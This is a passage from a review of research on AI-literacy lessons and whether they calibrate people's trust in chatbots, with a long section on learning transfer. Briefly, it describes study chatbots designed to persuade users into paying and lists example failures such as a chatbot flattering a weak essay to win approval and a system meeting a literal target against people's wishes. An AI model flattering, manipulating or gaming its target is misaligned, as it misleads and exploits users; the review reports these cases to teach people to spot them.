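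Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 out of 7 among the players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among those who watched the video. The two falls did not differ significantly. Because trust also fell in the video group, the fall among the players is not good evidence that learning how LLMs work makes people trust them less. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell because both lessons discussed AI's limitations.

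Next, each participant talked to a chatbot that tried to influence them. One chatbot asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another used any means to get money for no particular cause, and a third helped with a hotel booking while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". LLMimic reduced the odds that people went along with the chatbot by 42% (an odds ratio of 0.58). For example, if half of untrained people went along with it, about 37% of trained people would. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.96, or 26% to 49% of trained people in the same example.

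Whether this reduction is an improvement depends on the request. Players were less likely to comply in all three situations, including the charity appeal, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may build a general resistance to persuasion. They also see signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the video group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But participants knew they would not pay real money, and these averages exclude everyone who refused. Only about a third of the video group agreed to pay the chatbot with no cause, so the $60.82 average is based on few people.

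It is also unclear which part of the game produced the effect. Besides learning about the training process, LLMimic's players saw examples of manipulation, produced persuasive messages about losing weight, and learned how a chatbot can use emotional appeals and personal details. Someone who has just practised these techniques may recognise them a few minutes later without having understood anything about tokens. Neither self-rated literacy nor trust predicted who gave in, so the measured gain in literacy doesn't explain the effect. Testing a version of the game without the material on persuasion would help to identify the cause.

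### Telling people to be careful

A much simpler lesson is that AI makes mistakes and people should stay alert. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this with 131 people in four small experiments. Some participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, while others sorted pictures into real photographs and AI-generated images. They first did this alone, then in a later session with advice that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had made up. The advice was about 90% accurate at the beginning and end of the session, but in the middle its accuracy dropped in steps to 45%.

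All participants heard that the AI performed well but could make errors. One group also heard that human intuition is a useful guide to possible errors, and that they should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. This group accepted 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the right advice, compared with 46% and 86% in the other group.

Peters and Scharlau also scored how well people told the two categories apart, on a scale where 0 means guessing. Advice raised the cautioned group's scores by 0.85 and the other group's by 0.89. The cautioned group gained less from correct advice, and any protection against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance. Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit from the instruction.

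Average performance was worse when people were told to be sceptical, but the differences were tiny. A statement from TRR 318, the research group at Paderborn University behind the study, says that calling for scepticism tends to worsen performance. In the same statement, Peters says more accurately that the instruction had "hardly any impact on the use of advice given by AI".

The instruction may have failed because it didn't help people find the errors. Intuition may be unreliable for spotting AI-generated faces, for instance; Peters and Scharlau cite research in which people systematically mistook such faces for real ones. Participants noticed when the advice got worse, and their trust fell and did not recover. Yet once the advice improved, they performed as well with it as at the start, so lower trust had not stopped them from using it.

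General warnings might work better when people can easily check the advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most pictures but was always wrong about one type, where the cells were split 60 to 40 and anyone who looked carefully could see the error.

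In one experiment with 198 people, half read a warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. They misclassified 17% of the pictures the AI got wrong, compared with about 30% for people who read no warning. The two groups did about equally well on most of the other pictures, so the warning seems to have made people more selective about when to rely on the AI.

Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment with 243 people and did not get the same result. While the AI was advising them, people who had read the warning got 32% of these pictures wrong, compared with 35% for people who had not read it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third group, which worked without AI, got only 4% wrong, so even people who had read the warning were accepting advice they could have seen was wrong.

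The warning may have helped a little after the researchers switched the AI off. Error rates on the same type of picture were then 15% for people who had been warned and 24% for those who had not, compared with 6% for people who had never had AI advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes on their own. However, the two groups that had received AI advice did not differ significantly, so the evidence for this is weak.

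People may also forget a warning that they read only once. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three changes to an LLM's advice: adding a disclaimer, highlighting words with higher model uncertainty, and leaving the final answer implicit. The 400 participants answered difficult reasoning questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in a jar, first alone and then again after seeing the advice.

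The aids reduced overreliance, but they generally also made people less likely to follow correct advice. Only the disclaimer improved people's choices about when to follow the advice, and only on the law school questions. Repeating a warning therefore doesn't guarantee that people will apply it to the answers that are wrong.

### Caution, mechanism or specific failures

The table groups the trials by lesson content. It leaves out Morrill and Noetel's trial because Puppart and Aru describe the lesson only as a short text on AI literacy.

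| Trial | What people learned | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Yin's earlier experiment | Specific failure: unfamiliar data | Overreliance | Fell |
| Ayre and colleagues | Specific failures: personal health advice | Intention to ask ChatGPT | Fell only for higher-risk questions |
| Fan and colleagues | Mechanism, with examples of persuasion | Doing what a chatbot wanted | Fell for good and bad requests |
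| Peters and Scharlau | General caution | Sorting pictures with AI advice | Hardly changed |
| Vicente and Matute's two experiments | General caution | Errors while the AI was advising | Fell in the first, not clearly in the second |
| Bo and colleagues | General caution beside each answer | Choices about when to follow advice | Improved on one task of two |

Lessons about specific failures had the best results in these studies. This may be because someone who hears only "be careful" has to decide which of a chatbot's answers to be careful about. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that calibrated trust requires knowing when a system is likely to succeed or fail. The health lesson taught some of that directly.

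A lesson on how models work can also help learners decide which answers to check, but it often leaves them to work this out from the fact that a model predicts the next token. A teacher could add Kalai and colleagues' point that models are prone to errors about facts that appear only once in the training text.

The trials don't prove that specific lessons are better, because none in the table compared all three approaches. Ayre and colleagues also used an easier test in the health trial. They asked people what they intended to do with the kinds of question they had just learned about, whereas Peters and Scharlau gave people wrong advice and recorded whether they followed it. If Ayre and colleagues had shown participants a mix of true and false answers about gout, the animation might have made no more difference than a call for caution.

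A fairer comparison would randomly assign adults to lessons of equal length on being cautious, how chatbots work, or specific chatbot failures, with a fourth group learning about something unrelated. Everyone would then judge the same set of right and wrong chatbot answers, including some errors covered in the lesson on specific failures and some that weren't. Adults who took that lesson would probably be best at spotting the errors it covered. Those who learned how chatbots work might do better on the other errors, because they could apply the explanation to errors they hadn't been taught about.

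## AI lessons tested in schools

Nobody appears to have run that comparison in a school. The closest study is a small trial in Estonia. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned 36 final-year pupils to read one of two texts about ChatGPT, then showed them some of its right and wrong answers. Pupils who read the fuller text accepted fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the drop was larger for the right ones. A two-hour workshop in France had more encouraging results, but the study's design makes it less certain that the teaching caused them. Most other school studies measured what pupils knew or felt about AI, not what they did with its answers.

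### A four-minute text in Estonia

Both Estonian texts opened with the same introduction, which praised ChatGPT as a useful, always available helper. The control group read only this introduction, which took just under a minute. The taught group also read how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write prompts and what can go wrong. Their text described ChatGPT as "simply an extremely large statistical model", showed screenshots of real errors, and ended with the reminder that ChatGPT is "a tool, not a replacement for thinking". The group spent 4.3 minutes on the whole text.

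The pupils, aged 18 and 19, then tried eight puzzles from the Kangaroo mathematics competition, written for pupils about five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of GPT-4o's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Pupils decided whether to use the solution, and those who declined chose from four other answers. The wrong solutions looked plausible at first, but a careful reader could catch the errors. In a puzzle about a faulty scale, GPT-4o's working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still accepted the conclusion.

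The taught group accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right solutions, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Both estimates are very imprecise. Judging from the spread of the scores, the text's true effect on overreliance could be anything from a drop of about 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, and it could have raised underreliance by anywhere from 2 to 33 points.

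Puppart and Aru also dropped five pupils who spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text. They did not apply this rule to the control text, so the taught group may have ended up slightly more conscientious than the control group.

### Did the pupils get better at telling right from wrong?

Every pupil judged four right and four wrong solutions, so the percentages convert into numbers of decisions.

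| | Control group (17 pupils) | Taught group (19 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 55 of 68 (80.9%) | 48 of 76 (63.2%) |
| Right solutions rejected (underreliance) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) | 28 of 76 (36.8%) |
| Wrong solutions accepted (overreliance) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) | 37 of 76 (48.7%) |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 30 of 68 (44.1%) | 39 of 76 (51.3%) |
| Correct decisions | 85 of 136 (62.5%) | 87 of 152 (57.2%) |

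The taught group made a smaller share of correct decisions, 57.2% against 62.5%. A pupil who tossed a coin would average 50%.

The share of correct decisions depends partly on how readily pupils accept answers in general. Psychologists use an index called d′ ("d prime") to measure discrimination separately from that readiness:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

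Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A pupil who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. A trusting pupil who accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1. So does a suspicious pupil who accepts 50% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. The two are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the trusting pupil accepts more of both.

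For the Estonian groups, the steps are:

- Control group: z(0.809) − z(0.559) = 0.874 − 0.148, or about 0.73
- Taught group: z(0.632) − z(0.487) = 0.336 − (−0.033), or about 0.37

Discrimination (d′) in the taught group was therefore about half that in the control group. This estimate is calculated from group averages, and Puppart and Aru did not publish d′. The groups had only 17 and 19 pupils, so a few different decisions would change the estimate substantially.

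If the text had only made pupils more suspicious, their ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones (d′) would have matched the control group's. Of the 85 solutions they accepted, about 53 would then have been right and 32 wrong. The actual figures were 48 and 37. A difference of five decisions in each category is too small to show that the text harmed pupils' judgement, but it makes it hard to argue that the text improved it.

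Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains the result, because such an aversion should also have lowered acceptance of wrong solutions. But acceptance of wrong solutions did fall, by seven points, and the sample is too small to distinguish a seven-point fall from a fifteen-point one.

### Why the text may not have helped

The Estonian text warned specifically that ChatGPT can get even simple mathematical and logical problems wrong. Lessons about specific failures did comparatively well with adults, but this one was about a type of task, and all eight puzzles were of that type. It gave pupils a reason to distrust every solution but little help in finding the four bad ones. The warning might have worked better if pupils had been choosing which questions to ask ChatGPT, as the adults in the health trial were.

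Pupils also could not act on much of the text's practical advice, such as asking the same question several times and checking facts elsewhere, because they had only a fixed screenshot. They could still follow its advice to read the working.

Taking longer didn't clearly help either. Pupils who spent more time on wrong solutions accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but pupils who spent more time on right solutions rejected more of them (0.35). Slower pupils may have been more inclined to reject solutions, whether right or wrong.

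Pupils who rejected a wrong solution then had to find the right answer, which they did in 22 of 69 cases. Overall they got 43% of the puzzles right, whereas accepting the solution in every screenshot would have given them 50%. The design contributed to this, since Puppart and Aru removed ChatGPT's answer from the later options, so pupils who rejected a right solution could no longer get the puzzle right. Still, distrust is of limited use to pupils who have no better source. They can look up a suspect book title in a library catalogue, but for these puzzles they had only their own reasoning.

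The taught pupils nevertheless felt that they had learned something. On a four-point scale, they rated their improvement in understanding how ChatGPT works at 3.37, against 2.77 in the control group, and their improvement in understanding how to use it wisely at 3.42, against 2.77.

### Two hours of practice in France

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop that gave pupils a chance to practise. It compared 76 pupils who took the workshop with 40 who did not, all aged about 13 to 15 and at the same middle school. An earlier study by Abdelghani had found that pupils of this age often relied too much on ChatGPT for science problems.

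The workshop began with how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong. The class discussed common faults in chatbot answers. Small groups then received a goal and a prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer. They tried it on a chatbot, judged the result, and rewrote the prompt or asked a further question if needed. None of the exercises came from the later test.

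Two days later, both groups spent 90 minutes on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but three of the six prompts left out something important. To give an invented example, a problem might ask why an ice cube melts slowly in salt water, and the poor prompt might not mention the salt. Pupils weren't told that some prompts were poor. They had the problems on paper, so they couldn't paste the full text into the chatbot.

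| Measure | Workshop | No workshop | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% | 0.022 |
| Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% | 0.385 |
| Further question asked after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% | < 0.001 |
| d′ for good and poor prompts | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.150 |
| Final answers (out of 20) | 11.38 | 10.29 | 0.040 |

The evidence that the workshop helped pupils tell good prompts from poor ones is weaker than it appears from the first two rows. Workshop pupils accepted fewer poor prompts and almost as many good ones. But when Clerc and colleagues tested whether the workshop had affected acceptance of poor prompts more than good ones, the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.228), as could the difference in d′.

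The clearest result was that workshop pupils who had accepted a poor prompt were about twice as likely as those in the other group to ask the chatbot a further question. This matters in ordinary use because most people start with an imperfect prompt and can recover if they notice that the answer falls short. The researchers did not collect the conversations, to protect pupils' privacy, so it is unknown whether pupils supplied the missing detail or merely asked "are you sure?" There is some sign that the workshop group's questions were good ones, since asking them was associated with final answers that scored about five points higher out of 20. The other group showed no such benefit.

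Workshop pupils also seemed better at rewriting prompts. When pupils without the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers were about four points worse than when they kept it, while workshop pupils' answers were no worse. Telling pupils to question every prompt could therefore make their answers worse if they don't know which details to keep.

The study did not directly measure whether pupils could tell good answers from bad, but it did ask them whether they thought the chatbot's reply was correct. Workshop pupils' judgements depended more on whether the prompt had been good than the other group's did (p = 0.012). However, this comparison covered only cases where pupils had accepted the suggested prompt, and the two groups had accepted different prompts. The poor prompts also tended to produce vague or incomplete replies, which are easier to notice than false statements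 that sound confident. Neither the workshop nor the test covered checking facts against other sources.

### How far to trust the French result

Clerc and colleagues could not assign pupils at random, so they assigned whole classes according to the timetable. The groups gave similar answers to an AI questionnaire beforehand, but nobody had compared their ability in science. The analysis accounted for each pupil answering several problems, but apparently not for pupils in a class sharing teachers and classmates. The 40 pupils without the workshop could have come from as few as two classes, and one good science teacher might explain a gap of one point in 20.

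Absences add to the doubt. The test took place at the end of the school year, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed it. If they were less keen on school than the rest, leaving them out would have made the workshop group look better. The other group probably had absentees too, but its pupils had only one session to attend, so those who missed it were never counted. The comparison is fair if similar pupils were absent from both groups, which nobody can check. The analysis also excluded another 19 pupils who didn't finish all six problems.

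### Why the two lessons seem to disagree

Acceptance fell among taught pupils in both studies, by 18 points for right solutions and 7 for wrong ones in Estonia, and by 5 points for good prompts and 15 for poor ones in France. These patterns are opposite, but neither study establishes that its lesson changed how well pupils told good from bad, so the two may disagree less than their main results suggest.

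If the difference is real, practice is a plausible cause. The French pupils spent part of two hours predicting, testing and correcting, whereas the Estonian pupils read for a few minutes. The French pupils also had a working chatbot on which to use what they had learned. It is also probably easier to notice that a prompt leaves out the salt than to find a false step in a logic puzzle.

The studies also measured different things. Someone who rejects a good prompt can easily write another, but an Estonian pupil who rejected a correct solution had no way to fix the mistake. The French workshop may have taught pupils to ask better questions and keep asking, without improving their ability to spot a false answer. The Estonian trial measured that ability more directly and had the stronger design, but it tested far fewer pupils.

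The French data also give an idea of how rough the Estonian d′ values are. Calculated from the French group averages, d′ is 0.62 with the workshop and 0.38 without it. Clerc and colleagues calculated d′ for each pupil and got averages of 0.53 and 0.28. The gap between the groups is almost the same either way, but each value differs by about 0.1.

According to Haritz and colleagues, novices tend to reject AI outright, people with moderate AI literacy trust it most appropriately, and very experienced users may rely on it too much. The untaught pupils in these studies don't look like such novices, since they accepted more than half of the wrong solutions in Estonia and two-thirds of the poor prompts in France. Teenagers may know little about how a chatbot works yet use it constantly, so a single scale from novice to expert would not describe them well.

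Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced. The Estonian screenshots came from GPT-4o, and the French pupils mostly used GPT-4o mini, though some used other models as old as GPT-3.5. A current model would probably solve the Kangaroo puzzles, so pupils who had learned to expect mistakes on them could wrongly reject more correct answers.

### Courses that tested knowledge and attitudes

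A longer course might achieve more than either lesson, but researchers have mostly tested long courses in other ways. The Developing AI Literacy (DAILy) course has 22 lessons and takes 30 hours. Pupils train image-recognition models, look for bias in them, study how AI generates images, and explore how AI may affect their careers. *An Effectiveness Study of Teacher-Led AI Literacy Curriculum in K-12 Classrooms* (Zhang, Lee and Moore, 2024) compared 89 middle-school pupils who took the course with 69 who didn't take it but had the same two teachers a year earlier.

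The teachers had never taught AI. They prepared in a 20-hour reading group and then practised teaching pupils at summer camps for 30 hours. Pupils who took DAILy and those who did not began with similar scores on a multiple-choice test of AI concepts. At the end, the DAILy pupils scored 64% and the others 56%. This is good evidence that ordinary teachers can teach AI after training, though few schools could spare 50 hours to prepare each teacher.

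The year between the groups complicates the comparison. ChatGPT came out during the school year when the second group took DAILy, and AI was suddenly in the news. Pupils in that group came to see AI as more relevant to their lives, but might have done so without any lessons. Their interest in AI fell slightly, from 3.45 to 3.31 out of 5, a change that could be due to chance. One teacher said many pupils disliked learning how biased AI tools could be, and "felt they were offended".

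Zhang and colleagues also found that pupils who had DAILy lessons every day scored higher than those who had them once a week (68% against 61%). The teacher of the weekly lessons reported having to repeat material that pupils had forgotten. Each timetable had only one teacher, so the difference in scores could also come from the teaching.

Reviews that pool many studies report large gains. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026) combined 57 results from 16 articles and found that AI lessons raised AI literacy by an average of 0.89 standard deviations. *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms*, which covers 64 studies from 2019 to 2023, found an overall effect of 0.90. Lessons can clearly improve some scores, but the Estonian text raised pupils' ratings of their own knowledge by 0.70 and 0.76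 standard deviations without improving their decisions. A large gain in AI literacy is therefore not evidence that pupils' trust is better calibrated unless researchers measured that calibration.

*AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) also used self-ratings as its main outcome. It surveyed pupils aged 12 to 17 at three schools before and after one-off workshops. The workshops helped pupils recognise AI in services such as Spotify, Netflix and TikTok, but the surveys did not measure whether pupils used these services any differently.

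### Practice with prompts and with hallucinations

Two other school studies looked more closely at how pupils use chatbots, though neither had a comparison group. For *Learning to Use AI for Learning*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) developed an online module in which pupils write prompts for three situations, such as preparing for a geography quiz. An AI grades each prompt and explains the grade. The researchers tried the module in 11 classrooms and got usable data on how it affected pupils' prompts and confidence from 111 pupils in six of them, all in East Asia.

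Pupils averaged 4.4 on a six-question test about good prompts, both before and after the module. The prompts they wrote themselves were much weaker. Only 4% of pupils included any background, such as what they already knew, in the first exercise, and 11% did in the last. The group's confidence in using AI for learning nevertheless rose by about 10%.

Multiple-choice tests can mislead here, because pupils could recognise a good prompt without being able to write one. Their difficulty writing prompts also suggests that the poor prompts in the French study resembled pupils' own. Some of the feedback may have held pupils back, since the AI marker sometimes rated a prompt as too long because it included background. In the last exercise, a maths assignment due the next day, 36% of pupils explicitly asked for the answer, which the module was meant to discourage.

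Sivenas (2025), in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, focused on hallucinations. Over about eight hours, 109 Greek pupils aged 16 used ChatGPT-5 for tasks such as writing a CV and summarising a video. They also asked it questions that Sivenas had already found it answered wrongly, looked up the right answers, then searched for errors on topics of their own.

Many of the 36 pupils interviewed said they would now use ChatGPT only for subjects they already knew something about, so that they could catch mistakes. Sivenas calls this "epistemic safeguarding". The precaution is sensible, and children who know a subject well do notice errors in it. But pupils who followed it strictly would lose much of what makes a chatbot useful for learning, and would never practise checking an unfamiliar claim in another source. The interviewed pupils were also only stating their intentions, minutes after the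 lessons ended. Seven pupils still expected to get new knowledge from ChatGPT without questioning it.

The interviews also showed that pupils can easily misread a warning. Twenty-one were unsure about ChatGPT's accuracy, and all of them had read its on-screen notice that it can make mistakes. Twenty thought the notice referred to calculations and hadn't realised that it also covered invented facts. A teacher could quickly clear this up by asking the class what they think the notice means.

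The table separates what each of these studies observed pupils doing from what pupils reported or answered in a test.

| Study | Comparison group | Behaviour observed | Knowledge or attitudes measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Yes, random | Accepting right and wrong solutions | Self-rated knowledge, confidence |
| Clerc and colleagues | Yes, by class timetable | Accepting prompts, asking further questions, judging replies | Views of AI, awareness of own thinking |
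| Xiao and colleagues | No | Writing prompts | Test on prompts, confidence |
| Sivenas | No | None scored | Attitudes, anxiety, stated plans |
| Zhang and colleagues (DAILy) | Yes, previous year's pupils | None | Test of AI concepts, attitudes |
| Australian workshops | No | None | Self-rated knowledge, confidence |

### Larger trials without results yet

Several larger trials are under way or complete, and some will measure outcomes with little connection to reliance. *Promoting Middle School Students’ Ethical Awareness of AI* describes a randomised trial of a workshop that measures awareness of ethical issues among 1,500 pupils in Chinese cities. In *Using Generative AI Well*, Brenøe and Thieme (2026) randomly assign schools to add a 90-minute AI workshop to job-application training. Volunteers will rate the pupils' applications and mock interviews.

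A trial in Chongqing, China, measured reliance much better, although its 480 students attend vocational colleges and are past school age. Xiong (2026), in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, randomly assigned 24 classes to different kinds of practice in making career decisions, over four weekly sessions. Some used a chatbot, some followed steps for weighing evidence and alternatives, some did both and some did neither. The researchers later withdrew the steps and gave all the students who had trained with the chatbot the same ten pieces of AI advice. Some of the advice was right, some contained factual errors, and some ignored a constraint or lacked essential information. Students had to respond suitably to each piece and explain why, so those who trusted or doubted all of it would not score well.

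The trial has finished, but Xiong has not published the results. Xiong registered the trial only after it ended, which makes it harder to verify that he or she chose the main outcomes in advance. Also, 17 of the 120 students who had used only the chatbot missed the advice test, compared with 6 of the 120 who had followed the steps as well.

The largest trial tests the tool framing. Zeyang Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era*, planned to randomly assign about 60 Chinese middle school classes, with some 3,000 pupils, to a 45-minute lesson or their normal timetable. The pupils' usual teachers follow a script that presents AI as a tool that extends human abilities rather than competing with them. The lesson also covers what AI can and can't do and what people do best. Pupils then do tasks for small prizes, including fact-checking AI-generated content, looking for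 the reasons behind an AI's direct answer, and giving a chatbot enough context. They take tests within 48 hours and again after three months, which would show whether any effect lasts beyond the two days covered by the French study.

The trial was due to end in July 2026, and no results had appeared by early December. Its register entry is inconsistent about the design. One part lists 60 classes, while another lists two groups of 25 and has the lesson labelled an "anti-fraud module", which is probably left over from a different study.

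Even clear results would leave the effect of describing AI as a tool largely untested, because the comparison classes have no AI lesson. Any 45-minute lesson on AI might have the same effect, however the teacher described AI. A third group, taught the same content with AI described as a pattern-matcher or an agent, would have shown whether the description matters. The fact-checking task will also be informative only if some of the AI-generated content is true.

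## Whether learning about one AI system carries over to another

Pupils who learn about AI at 13 will probably use quite different systems by the time they leave school. A lesson that improved their judgement of one chatbot would be worth much less if the improvement didn't carry over to other systems. Psychologists call applying earlier learning in a new situation "transfer", and they have argued for more than a century about how often it happens.

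*Rethinking Transfer*, by Bransford and Schwartz, describes a 1901 experiment in which Thorndike and Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of rectangles and then tested them on circles and triangles. The practice helped little. This result counted against the belief, held by many educators at the time, that Latin and other demanding subjects trained the mind in general. It also gives reason to doubt that spotting a chatbot's invented book titles makes a pupil a better judge of AI as a whole.

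### Near and far transfer

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame the long argument about transfer on researchers who compared very different kinds of it. They propose nine dimensions to tell these kinds apart. Three concern what transfers: how specific or general the learned skill is, what change in performance should result (such as greater speed or accuracy), and how much the learner has to remember without prompting. The other six concern the context. The table gives examples of each for a pupil who has had a lesson on chatbots that invent facts.

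| Dimension of context | Nearer | Farther |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Another chatbot's answers about history | An agent's purchases |
| Physical context | The same classroom | At home |
| Time | Later in the lesson | Two years later |
| Function | A school exercise | Planning a holiday |
| Social context | Working alone, as in the lesson | Deciding with friends |
| Modality | Typed text, as in the lesson | A spoken conversation |

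A new situation can be close to the original lesson in some ways and far from it in others. Pupils in the French workshop did new tasks after two days, but in the same school and with a similar kind of chatbot, and Clerc and colleagues call for longer studies of retention and transfer. The Estonian pupils judged ChatGPT's answers right after reading about ChatGPT. Neither trial can show whether a lesson would help a 16-year-old supervise an AI agent at home, a situation far from the original lesson in nearly every row of the table.

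Barnett and Ceci think it is a mistake to sum up far transfer in one number. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but for many important questions, nobody has tested the relevant conditions. The useful question about AI lessons is therefore which parts transfer, to what, and after how long.

### The general and the tumour

The best-known experiments on transfer use a medical puzzle. A doctor can destroy a patient's stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do so also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet.

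Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, first gave some students a story about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on every road would explode if the whole army passed, so the general sent small groups down many roads at the same time. When students could reread the story and knew that it might contain a hint, 76% found at least part of the ray solution, compared with 8% of students who had read no story. A third group read a version in which the general divided the army in the same way to solve a different problem, how to put on an impressive parade, and 49% of that group found the solution.

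Students did much worse when nobody told them that the story was relevant. In another experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, one of them about the general's attack, in what they were told was a recall task. A few minutes later they tried the medical puzzle. When told that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students (92%) solved it. Without that hint, only 3 of 15 (20%) did, and two of those three solutions were incomplete. Both groups remembered the general's story about equally well, so the students without a hint had the knowledge but didn't notice that it applied.

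*Transfer*, a review of research for biology teaching, reports that students often learn a concept but fail to recognise it in a new context. The same could happen with lessons about AI. A pupil might correctly explain on a test that fluent text can be false, but not apply that idea when an AI agent reports that it has booked a train ticket.

Earlier learning can also mislead people. In a further experiment, Gick and Holyoak had students solve the general's problem themselves before they tried the medical one. Of those who suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, 42% then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the others. Spreading them out doesn't work, because the healthy tissue receives the same rays as the tumour. Similarly, a pupil who has learned to look up a chatbot's facts might check every date in an agent's message to the class without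 asking whether the agent has already sent it.

These experiments used one target puzzle and a few stories, and the groups without a hint were small. They are better evidence of why transfer fails than of how often it would fail in a school.

### Several examples, a principle, and practice in using it

In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak gave students one story and a statement of the general idea behind its solution, but the statement didn't noticeably help them solve a new problem. The same kind of statement helped a great deal when it came with two stories.

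Comparing the stories also helps. In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989), students read two stories with the same solution. Of those who had to write down how the stories were similar, 47% then solved the medical puzzle without a hint, compared with 16% of those who read both stories without comparing them.

Students who had compared the stories lost their advantage when they spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before seeing the puzzle. Only 11% of them solved it without a hint, about the rate expected of people who had read no story. After a week, the figure was 7%. Because the result after half an hour was nearly as poor as after a week, Catrambone and Holyoak conclude that the change of context was the main obstacle. Most AI lessons ask pupils to apply what they learn across a bigger change of context, from a worksheet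 to a phone.

Results were better in the last experiment, which used stronger teaching. In it, 23 students studied three stories and answered detailed questions about what the stories had in common, including why it mattered that the soldiers arrived together. A week later, 74% solved the puzzle without a hint. This is encouraging, but the experiment had no group with fewer stories or vaguer questions, so it is unclear which change produced the result. The researchers had also reworded the puzzle to mention rays that reach the tumour "all at once", which points towards the solution, and students are unlikely to get a similar clue when they use a real AI system.

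An AI lesson built on these findings might compare three failures:

- a chatbot that invents a book title, partly because tests reward a guess over "I don't know"
- a chatbot that praises a weak essay because its training gave too much weight to users' approval
- a self-driving car that goes at 125 miles an hour because its passenger asked to arrive as fast as possible

Pupils who compare AI systems without guidance might conclude only that computers do silly things. Students in Catrambone and Holyoak's earlier experiments similarly often noted that both stories had a hero who saved the day. A teacher could ask more specifically what each system was rewarded for or told to do, and what people actually wanted. This could help pupils see that a system can do well on the target people gave it and still fail to do what they wanted.

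Pupils would then need practice in recognising when the principle applies. The misspelled world map is a good example of a case where it doesn't, because the request was clear enough and the tool was bad at drawing words. A class that blamed every failure on a badly chosen target would be overusing the principle.

### Learning the next system faster

Bransford and Schwartz think that many experiments test for transfer in the wrong way. The usual test denies people books, colleagues and feedback and checks whether they can solve a new problem at the first attempt. Outside the laboratory, people can normally look things up and try again. Bransford and Schwartz therefore propose also measuring preparation for future learning, which is how well earlier lessons help someone learn something new.

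They illustrate the difference with a study in which ten- and eleven-year-olds and college students planned how to save bald eagles from extinction. Neither group produced a workable plan. But when asked to list questions to research, the children mostly asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked about habitats, predators and which specialists a recovery plan would need. The college students' schooling seemed to have taught them what to find out. This evidence is only suggestive, since college students differ from children in more than schooling, and nobody checked whether the better questions led to better plans.

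An experiment on teaching psychology provides firmer support. Some college students looked for patterns in simplified data from memory experiments, while others summarised a textbook chapter about the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture. The students who had worked with the data were much better at predicting the results of a new experiment. A third group, which analysed the data twice but heard no lecture, did very poorly. Analysing the data had prepared students to learn from an explanation, and the researchers would have missed this benefit if they had tested the students before the lecture.

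Software is the nearest comparison to AI. Bransford and Schwartz cite research in which people who already knew one text editor learned a second. The effect of their earlier experience was much clearer on the second day than on the first. In other research, people who had learned how a word processor was organised picked up new programs faster than people who had learned a set of procedures, although the conceptual teaching usually takes longer. By analogy, a pupil who understands that an agent has a goal, some information and a list of permitted actions might make better use of the instructions for a new agent.

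Most programs behave the same way every time, however, so someone learning a word processor soon finds out which button was wrong. AI errors can go unnoticed for much longer. Learning from experience is also less useful if the first mistake does serious harm. For example, a pupil may let an agent send private photographs before learning to supervise it well. Tests of AI lessons need to measure pupils' first decisions as well as their later learning.

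### Lessons on websites and misinformation

Researchers have tested transfer more directly in lessons about online information. Professional fact-checkers who reach an unfamiliar website tend to leave it quickly and look for information about it elsewhere, a habit called lateral reading. In a 2022 trial by Sam Wineburg and colleagues, high-school teachers in one US school district taught this habit in six 50-minute lessons. The 271 pupils in their classes improved significantly more at judging online material than 228 pupils in matched classes that had normal lessons. The trial was not randomised, but it took place in ordinary classrooms.

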